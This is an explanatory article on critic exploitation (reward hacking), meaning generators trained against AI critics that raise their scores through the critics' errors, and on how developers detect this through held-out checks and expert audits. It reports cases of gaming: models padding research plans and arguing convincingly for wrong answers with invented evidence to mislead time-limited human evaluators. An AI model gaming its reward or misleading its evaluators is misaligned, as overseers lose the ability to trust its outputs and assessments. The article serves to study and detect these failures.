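# Detecting critic exploitation where no correctness check exists

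## What is critic exploitation, and why is it hard to see without an answer key?

Critic exploitation is a failure that can occur when developers train one AI model, the generator, on the judgements of another, the critic. The generator produces text or code, the critic scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator to raise its scores. Scores may rise because the work gets better or because the generator produces more outputs that the critic overrates. Critic exploitation is the part of the rise caused by the critic's mistakes. Researchers mostly discuss it under the broader name "reward hacking", and they call the critic a judge, verifier, grader or reward model.

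Consider a developer who wants to train a language model to write sound research arguments, which here are short cases for or against a claim. The model, called the generator, writes several arguments for each question, and a critic scores them. The training algorithm then makes the generator more likely to write arguments like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write arguments like the rest. This repeats for hundreds of steps. The critic's score is a proxy score because it stands in for soundness, which the developer can't measure directly. A gold label is a judgement the developer trusts more than the critic's. It might come from an answer key, an expert or a slower and stronger procedure, and it can still be wrong. Training without gold labels, as this developer does, is less expensive but risky.

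Critic exploitation doesn't require the generator to intend to deceive, because training reinforces an argument that scored well by accident as much as one that scored well on its merits. It can also happen without any change to a model's weights. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and *Review Arcade* (2026) applies it to authors who revise their papers in response to reviews written by language models.

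### One hundred arguments

Suppose the critic reads 100 arguments before training and approves 60, of which 50 are sound and 10 are wrong acceptances. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it never rejects a sound argument. After training, the generator writes 100 new arguments on similar questions, and the critic approves 80. A group of experts with unlimited time would find that 52 of those 80 are sound. Approval has risen by 20 points, of which sound work accounts for 2 and wrong acceptances for 18.

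The developer has no such group of experts and sees only that approvals rose from 60 to 80. Real improvement could have produced the same two numbers. If the generator had learned to write 75 sound arguments, and the critic had stayed as lenient towards bad ones as before, the critic would also have approved 80.

| | Before training | After, with exploitation | After, with real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
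| Arguments the critic approves | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Sound arguments | 50 | 52 | 75 |
| Wrong acceptances | 10 | 28 | 5 |
| Share of bad arguments the critic approves | 20% (10 of 50) | 58% (28 of 48) | 20% (5 of 25) |

If the outputs were answers to arithmetic problems, a short script could fill in the second row by comparing them with the answer key. Research arguments have no answer key, so only the first row is available without extra work.

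An obvious remedy is to measure the critic's error rate before training and correct for it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give the formula for this. If the critic's errors depend on nothing except whether an output is good or bad, then

approval rate = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × share of sound outputs,

where *f* is the share of bad outputs that the critic approves and *m* the share of good ones that it rejects. Here *f* is 0.2 and *m* is 0, so an approval rate of 0.8 implies that 75% of the arguments are sound. That is correct in the last column of the table and wrong by 23 arguments in the column beside it, because there *f* did not stay at 0.2.

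Whether *f* stays constant depends on the kind of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors, which affect good or bad outputs at a fixed rate regardless of content, from systematic errors, which depend on the question and on features of the output such as a keyword. A generator can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, and when it does, the error rate changes during training. In one of their experiments, a model practised decimal sums under a checker altered to accept near misses. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

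A critic's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to what will happen in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, note that training can reinforce a flaw only if the generator sometimes produces it and the critic accepts it, so the risk depends on the product of the two rates. They trained a small model on mathematics against several critics. On hard problems, the generator exploited a critic with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three. The more accurate critic accepted a few strings much more often, such as a lone opening brace, that the researchers had taught the generator to produce occasionally.

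### What the score adds together

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the critic's score as a sum of three terms:

critic score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias covers everything in an output that moves the score without making the work better, such as length, flattery or praise of itself. Noise is the scatter that follows no pattern. If the noise is centred on zero it largely cancels over many outputs, and training cannot push it up, because no feature of the text produces it. That leaves

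change in average score = change in average quality + change in average bias.

With 100 arguments scored 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, each wrong acceptance adds one to the total bias. The exploited generator's 20 points are 2 of quality plus 18 of bias. The improved generator's 20 points are 25 of quality minus 5 of bias, since it writes fewer bad arguments for the critic to wrongly accept. The developer has one equation with two unknowns, quality and bias. Scoring ten thousand arguments would measure the 20 points more precisely but would not show how much comes from each.

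Wang and colleagues could track the terms separately in their experiments because they had put a known bias into the critic. They define reward hacking as a rise in bias while true quality stays flat or falls. Sound work rose by 2 in the toy example, so the example would not count as reward hacking under their definition. Critic exploitation is better understood as a matter of degree, because a developer who believes in a 20-point gain when only 2 points are real is badly misinformed, even though quality rose.

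A mix of real improvement and exploitation is probably normal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that both occur as the proxy score rises. This is plausible because a single training update reinforces every output that scored well, whether or not it deserved to. Good and bad habits also appear together. Arguments that list objections to their own thesis are often better, so training that favours sound arguments will also favour lists of objections, even when the argument answers none of them. Wang and colleagues found in six training runs that the generator began to exploit a biased feature earlier when that feature had appeared more often alongside real success in the first 60 steps.

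Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, ran the loop on real research plans. The generator was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the critic was a frozen copy of it. The critic's one advantage was a rubric for each research goal, a list of criteria that another model had extracted from the published paper the goal came from. The critic's scores kept rising throughout training. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, graded the same plans but supplied no reward, and its scores began to diverge from the critic's at about step 120. The researchers noticed more and more superfluous detail in the later plans and suspected that it was fooling the critic.

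The researchers kept the model from step 100, and much of its improvement was real. Machine learning experts preferred its plans to the original model's 70% of the time, but judged them more feasible only 36% of the time. The critic's scores for cost and effort had risen steadily while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell. The critic's overall score therefore rose as the plans became substantially more thorough but less practical, and the loss of practicality began before the two models' overall scores diverged.

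### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much critic exploitation a developer can detect depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly classifies research by how people evaluate it, separating research that tries to raise a number, normal science, and conceptual research.

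A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nearly anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgement is wrong in systematic ways. An expert's approval is weak evidence that work on such a task is correct, which concerns them particularly in AI safety research.

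Philosophical arguments are especially hard to check for correctness. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) deal with questions that have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one. They hold that people can still assess a particular argument in context more reliably than they can settle the underlying question, so they collected expert ratings of 951 critiques.

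One of Cooper and colleagues' examples shows a language model wrongly accepting a bad critique. The text being critiqued claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise only reports what she believes, and the moral content comes in with the claim that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness, and wrote that the argument committed a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest errors on the dataset, so its typical verdict is better. But a generator trained against a critic that makes such errors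 would get high marks for objections that resemble the standard ones and miss the point.

The experts agreed closely about Aunt Dahlia, but they do not always agree. Four raters put the strength of a critique of approval voting anywhere from 0.55 to 0.94, although their overall marks all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. Gold labels for fuzzy work are therefore uncertain too.

### Two faults that raise the same number

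A critic can be wrong because it misapplies its criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two in their study of rubric-based training in medicine and science. Suppose a rubric item for research arguments reads "states the strongest objection and answers it". A critic misapplies this criterion if it gives credit to an argument that states the objection but doesn't answer it. In the study's data, accepting one half of a two-part requirement was the most common error, making up about a third of the cases in which the training critic gave credit that three stronger models unanimously withheld.

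If a rubric has no item about whether an argument's main premise is true, a critic can apply the rubric perfectly and still approve an argument built on a false one. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar after they switched to a much more accurate critic. Strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges who assessed overall quality without it preferred the answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

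Misapplied criteria and missing criteria need different remedies. A better critic will misapply fewer criteria, but it can't apply one that nobody wrote. Comparing critics that all use the same rubric won't reveal a missing criterion either. The feasibility problem in the work of Goel and colleagues was at least partly misapplication, because their grading instructions asked for plans that were efficient in cost and effort, and the critic was bad at judging whether plans were.

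### What a check has to bring

A developer needs a second measurement to tell how much of the rise in the score reflects quality and how much reflects bias. The generator must not have been optimised against this measurement, and the measurement's errors must differ from the training critic's.

To see why, suppose a second critic judges the same 100 arguments. It also approves every sound argument and 20% of bad ones, but its mistakes are unrelated to the features that the generator learned to produce. It approves 60 arguments before training and 80 after real improvement, the same as the training critic. After exploitation, it approves only about 62 (the 52 sound arguments and a fifth of the 48 bad ones), while the training critic approves 80, and this gap reveals the exploitation. If the second critic instead has the same weaknesses as the training critic, a shared blind spot, it approves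 80 in both cases. The developer then can't tell improvement from exploitation, even if the second critic was kept entirely out of training.

Both conditions are easy to break without noticing. Optimisation includes choosing between models as well as updating them, so a developer who saves twenty versions of a generator and keeps the one that a second critic scores highest has favoured versions that this critic overrates. Goel and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet's scores to develop their method and to decide where to stop, so those scores were no longer fully held out (kept away from training, tuning and model selection). They ran their study with human experts once, at the end.

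Different critics often make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models, used together as judges, provide about as much information as two independent votes. People differ more from a language model than another model does, but they are not neutral judges. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train on human approval, the mistakes that remain are mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

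## What does exploitation look like where answers can be checked?

Researchers can tell real improvement from exploitation if the task has an answer key, or if they treat one critic as the standard of truth and train the generator against another. In both cases, they can track quality alongside the proxy score during training. A developer without an answer key can't repeat these measurements, but the results show what pattern any substitute check has to detect.

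### A simulated gold critic

Later papers build on an early measurement by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model, the gold critic, labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. The researchers trained smaller critics, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a generator against one of the smaller critics and scored the same outputs with the gold critic, whose scores did not affect the optimisation.

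They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the training critic scores highest, without changing the generator. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the training critic's scores to update the generator, as in the loop described earlier.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small training critic chose the correct answer, "A sponge", from 10 attempts, but chose an answer about a tornado from 100. The proxy score of the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, but on average over many prompts, the gold score rises, peaks and then declines as the number of attempts grows, while the proxy score keeps rising.

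### How far the generator has moved

To plot these curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the optimised generator has moved from the starting model:

KL = average of log(*p* / *p*₀),

where *p* is the probability that the optimised generator gives to an answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer, and the average runs over answers that the optimised generator writes. KL is zero if the two models behave identically. It behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers worked with its square root, *d* = √KL. For best-of-n selection, KL depends only on the number of answers: KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms throughout.

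Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the gain in average gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold critic's scores. The constant α describes how much quality a given amount of optimisation initially adds, and β how quickly that benefit declines. Both constants depend on the training critic and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it at *n* = 60,000, where its prediction held up. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

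The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero, which is at *d* = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not estimates from the paper, the peak is at *d* = 2, where KL is 4, *n* is about 147 and the gold score is 1. The last column below assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of *d*. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it grew roughly linearly.

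| Answers per prompt (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gold score | Proxy score (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.80 |

In this example, most of the exploitation up to the peak happens between 10 and 147 answers, while quality is still improving. Over that range the proxy score rises by 0.98, but true quality rises by only 0.17. A developer who stopped exactly at the peak would still believe the gain was 2.4 when the true gain was 1.

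For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at log *d* = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at *d* ≈ 4.5, a KL of about 20, with a gold score of about 1.8. The score also falls more slowly after the peak than it does for best-of-n. At twice the peak distance, the whole gain is gone under the best-of-n formula, whatever the constants, but about 61% of it remains under the reinforcement learning formula.

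### Why the gold score falls

Part of the gap between the scores comes from selecting for luck. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a given proxy score, the expected real share of each point above average is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Random errors in the critic's scores no longer cancel out when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers, because the critic is more likely to have overrated those. If the scoring errors and the answers' true quality have equal variance, then on average half of each extra point reflects better quality.

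But luck of this kind can't explain a decline, because under these assumptions the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the critic's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the critic may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They attribute β mostly to this failure. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that such a symptom does not by itself identify the mechanism, so Gao and colleagues' explanation is best treated as a plausible reading of the curves.

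Larger training critics had a smaller β, which would fit with their coping better with unfamiliar outputs. More training data also helped, although critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the generator mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

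A developer can compute KL without gold labels, but predicting the peak in order to stop before it requires α and β, which are fitted to gold scores the developer doesn't have. A safe distance for one method is also a poor guide to a safe distance for another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection to reach a comparable stage. Penalising the generator for its distance from the starting model, a common safeguard, raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

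### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a generator directly on preference data, with no separate critic. GPT-4's comparisons of the generator's outputs with human answers served as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic in KL.

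Another gap is the effect of the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference labels but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later work often takes the critic as given. Developers often need to know how far they can optimise against a critic trained on a few thousand labels before its scores become unreliable, and the 2022 curves don't show this.

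Many critics are now language models that read a rubric, and the divergence appears with them as well, as in the research-plan training of Goel and colleagues. The divergence can also be abrupt, as in the decimal-sum experiment of Egashira and colleagues. Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might break down for models that could actively manipulate a critic, which theirs could not. The general shape of their 2022 curves has held up better than any specific number taken from them.

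### When people are the check

Gao and colleagues treated the gold critic as correct by definition. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, put people in the position of the check and compared their verdicts with an answer key. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a critic that has learned to predict human preferences.)

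In the question-answering task, the generator read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In the programming task, the generator wrote a Python program, and evaluators had 10 minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the benchmark, 34 on average. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

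Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two critics in separate runs. One had learned from human ratings of arguments for this task, and the other from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the critic was a script that ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

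| | Question answering, task-specific critic | Question answering, general critic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

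After the generators were trained against the task-specific critic, the evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. The evaluators used the full 3 minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards. Wen and colleagues also trained generators on true correctness as a control. Correctness improved, and wrong acceptances rose far less than they had with the flawed critics. This points to the critics' errors as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

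The trained question-answering model argued more coherently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs more often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that reassuring explanations attached to bad solutions similarly misled language-model critics in code training.

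This result is evidence against treating human approval as a gold standard, even though the evaluators' verdicts were held out of training and the generator could not have learned from them. The training critics had inherited or imitated human weaknesses. On programs, the two-test critic's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and above the 0.49 between evaluators and true correctness. A generator that learned to satisfy the critic therefore also learned much of what would satisfy the evaluators. A developer who used these evaluators as an independent check would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and reasonably concluded that training had worked.

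The study is evidence against relying on quick approval, but it does not show how well slower or more expert evaluators would do. The answer key for the question-answering task also came from people, who had no time limit.

### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found problems that the original paper had not mentioned. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The critics never saw the story. Because the generator usually couldn't work out the right answer and the critic couldn't reward it for being right, the generator could learn little except how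 to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then changed the question-answering setup with the general critic by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer generator that could fit it, and asking for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original run. They attribute the original exploitation to the missing text, but it didn't return when they cut the story again and kept the new generator and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, without the earlier pattern of a rising proxy score and falling accuracy. The missing story therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but something about the older generator or its prompts seems to have contributed to the exploitation.

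Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That is true of some human review, but Chandna and colleagues still seem right that the experiment reveals little about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. However, they did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The human results still show that approval can rise when correctness does not, because people who had the full passage accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. Withholding the information a critic needs to settle the question is a defect in a reading test, but lacking it may be close to normal in work that has no answer key.

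### A rising proxy score gives no warning

In the same dispute, Chandna and colleagues saw the proxy score rise both in their rerun of the original setup and in the corrected one, but accuracy fell slightly in the first and rose by 23 points in the second. The sizes of the two score increases can't be compared, because the two critics' scales are not comparable. The proxy scores therefore couldn't show which run had improved accuracy, the same difficulty as in the example of the hundred arguments, but in real training runs.

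The curves in Gao and colleagues' paper support the same conclusion. The proxy score is still rising when the gold score peaks, and it doesn't fall afterwards, so a developer who waits for the training critic's score to look wrong will notice exploitation too late. But a rising score isn't proof of exploitation, because accuracy rose together with the proxy score in the corrected run.

All of this depends on the gold standard not being exploited too. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it measures how far the training critic departs from the gold critic, but not how far the gold critic departs from what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Their riddle is a smaller example. From 30,000 attempts, the training critic picked an answer about potholes. The gold critic scored that answer 0.55,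 compared with 0.48 for the sponge, so the curve for that prompt shows the mistake as an improvement in quality.

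## What can an audit by outside experts show?

In an audit, outside experts read a sample of the generator's outputs from before and after training and judge whether the work is sound. Keeping their verdicts out of training means the generator is not optimised directly for their approval, but the experts may still share the training critic's weaknesses, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. How much an audit can show depends on its design, how many outputs the experts read, and how many of the faults they recognise.

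### Designing the audit

The developer of the research-argument generator would start with questions not used in training and have both the original and the trained generator answer each one. Experts would then see the two arguments labeled A and B, in random order, with nothing to show which generator wrote which. The developer should fix the questions, the criteria and the main comparison before anyone reads an output. Otherwise it's easy to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

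Length and style can reveal which version is the trained one, or sway votes regardless of the arguments' quality. The simplest control is a word limit on both versions. A developer can also have an editor put both arguments into the same format, but the editor may repair a flaw or introduce one, so someone has to check the edits.

Experts should say whether each argument is sound as well as which one they prefer, because they may prefer one even when both are bad. An expert who calls an argument unsound should name the false premise or missing step so that a second expert can check it.

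The faults an audit finds depend partly on what the experts are asked to look for. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate the novelty and feasibility of research ideas written by language models. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 such research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it. An audit should therefore include specific questions about the faults a developer suspects, as well as general questions.

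Two or three experts should judge each output so that the developer can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two experts who each approve 90% of arguments at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for these two experts and would be 1 if they always agreed. High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because experts can miss the same kinds of errors.

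The experts' verdicts must not be used to train the model, revise the rubric or decide when to stop training. The experts must also do the judging themselves, or the developer may get the opinion of another critic instead of theirs. Goel and colleagues caught one annotator using a language model in a pilot for their study of research plans. They then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, such as a command to prefer plan A, which might expose anyone who pasted the task into a language model.

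### How many outputs must the experts read?

Call an output exploitative if it scores well only because of the critic's errors. If a share *p* of outputs is exploitative and experts recognise a share *r* of those they read, the chance of catching at least one in *n* random outputs is

1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 5% and *r* = 1, this reaches 95% at *n* = 59. If experts recognise only half of the exploitative outputs (*r* = 0.5), it reaches 95% at *n* = 119.

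| Share of outputs that are exploitative | Outputs to read if experts recognise all | Outputs to read if experts recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If experts find no exploitation in 59 outputs, the exploitation they can recognise probably affects fewer than 5% of all outputs. If they miss half of it, the true share could be close to 10%.

Critics approve some bad outputs even before training, so finding one afterwards doesn't show that training caused it. In the example of the hundred arguments, 10 of the 60 that the critic approved before training were bad (17%), against 28 of the 80 it approved afterwards (35%). By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an audit needs about 86 approved arguments from before training and 86 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If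 three experts each spend 45 minutes on every argument, the audit takes 387 hours of expert time. If the experts recognise only half of the bad arguments in each group, the audit needs just over 200 arguments per group.

The developer doesn't know *r* but can estimate it by planting errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests automatic review systems on papers with deliberately inserted errors, so it is clear what the systems should find. The same method would work on human auditors. If experts catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 50%, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 27% to 73%. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because training may have favoured errors that are hard to notice, whereas the planted errors were not optimised against a critic.

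### Oversampling the highest scores

Exploitative outputs should be more common among those the critic scores highest, so experts can find them faster by reading more top-scoring outputs. If 20% of the top-scoring outputs are exploitative, compared with 5% of all outputs, reading 14 top-scoring outputs gives about the same chance of finding at least one exploitative output as reading 59 random ones.

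The exploitation rate in such a sample is higher than the rate among all the arguments, so the developer has to reweight it. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 arguments. Experts read 60 of the 100 with the highest scores and find 12 exploitative ones, then read 60 of the other 900 and find 2. The raw rate is 14 in 120, or nearly 12%. But each top-scoring argument in the sample represents 100/60 ≈ 1.67 arguments, and each of the others represents 900/60 = 15. The estimated total is 12 × 1.67 + 2 × 15 = 50, or 5% of all the arguments.

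Most of that estimate comes from two cases found among the ordinary outputs, and a third would raise it from 5% to 6.5%. Oversampling is therefore good for finding examples but less good for measuring how common they are. A developer who reads only the top scorers can't estimate the overall rate. The outputs from before training need to be sampled by the same rule, or the comparison will mix the effect of training with the effect of selection.

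### Why an audit wears out

Suppose a developer audits twenty versions of a generator and keeps the one that experts like best. Even if all twenty are only as good as the original, their audit results will differ by chance. With 300 independent verdicts on each version, the standard error of a 50% preference rate is about 2.9 percentage points, so the best of the twenty will on average appear to win about 55% of comparisons with the original. Keeping that version also makes the audit a target for optimization, just as selecting on a second critic's scores would do to those scores.

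The same thing can happen more slowly when a developer adjusts the rubric after reading the experts' comments, or trains a new critic on their verdicts. Those verdicts are then no longer independent evidence about the new model. It is sounder to use cheaper checks during development, save an untouched set of questions and new experts for the end, and report every audit, including those that went badly.

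*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark on which thirty referees reviewed 39 written proofs double-blind, with two or three referees for each proof. The referees could weigh novelty and exposition as well as correctness, but their judgements were subjective. Such an audit is also expensive because it must be repeated for every system tested.

### An audit of trained research plans

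Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Each goal went to three experts, who spent 45 minutes apiece on it, for a total of 225 hours. They compared the plans before seeing the rubric, so its criteria couldn't shape their preferences.

The researchers had already limited plan length during training. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy each rubric item and language-model critics tend to favour length. The researchers then let the model reason at any length, but a final plan over 750 words lost one point from a reward whose maximum was one, so it could never score above zero.

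| Criterion | Experts' preference for the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. This is a smaller change than the 70% preference might suggest. The lower marks for clarity and feasibility show that a single preference question isn't enough, and that a word cap has limits, because a model can still pack more steps into the same 750 words.

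Experts were unanimous on 33 goals, 31 of them in favour of the trained model. If each expert had favoured the trained plan with probability 0.7, whatever the goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses. So the experts seem to have agreed about particular goals little more than they would by chance, though tied ratings could have hidden some agreement. The average over 300 judgements is still informative, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either side, but one expert's verdict on one plan is much weaker evidence.

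The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. This supports the items in the rubrics, but the experts weren't asked to list what the rubrics had left out. When they applied the rubrics themselves, they judged that the original model's plans satisfied 73.8% of items and the trained model's 79.8%. Three stronger language models graded far more strictly on the full test set. GPT-5-Thinking, for example, gave the original model 18.1% and the trained model 23.2%. But all three recorded gains of 5 to 7 points, close to the experts' 6. The whole rise is therefore unlikely to have come from errors peculiar to the training critic, although graders who use the same rubric also share its omissions.

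Some of the other results look like over-optimisation. The researchers trained separate models for medical papers and for recent preprints from several sciences, and had the three stronger models compare plans without the specific rubrics. Claude 4 Sonnet preferred the trained model's plans only 28.5% of the time in medicine and 29.3% for the preprints. Yet the rubric scores Claude gave, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, had risen with training for both models. Perhaps training raised the rubric scores but worsened something else that affected Claude's comparisons of whole plans.

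However, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained plans in both fields, and Claude may be the poorer judge. On the machine learning goals, Claude's preferences matched the expert majority only 50% of the time (kappa 0.08), compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking (kappa 0.44) and 74% for Gemini (kappa 0.27). The disagreement remains unresolved because there are no expert verdicts on the medical plans or the preprints.

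The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, suggest a source of the complexity. For a smaller model, they compared training on both the specific rubrics and the general guidelines with training on either alone. The three language models preferred the plans from the combined method overall, but judged them more feasible only 16% of the time against guidelines alone and 29% against specific rubrics alone, probably because every added requirement rewards a generator for adding steps. In another ablation, removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised Claude's rubric score from 23.3% to 29.7%. The researchers read the resulting plans and noticed no obvious exploitation, but an informal reading is much weaker evidence than a blind audit.

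Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the expert study covered only one field and only the final model, and that nobody carried out the plans. Because the final model came from step 100, the experts never saw the later plans that the researchers suspected of exploiting the critic. The audit is good evidence that training had improved the plans in several respects by step 100, but it doesn't show whether experts would have noticed the later exploitation.

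### Experts can be persuaded too

The main objection to expert audits is that training may make bad work more convincing to experts as well as to the critic. Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected about 59% of wrong answers before training against the task-specific critic, but only 35% afterwards. If experts caught bad research arguments at those same rates, they would flag about 6 of the 60 approved arguments before training and 10 of the 80 afterwards. The flagged share would rise only from 10% to 12%, while the true share of bad arguments doubled from 17% to 35%. A larger sample would not correct this error, because experts would still miss the same proportion of bad arguments.

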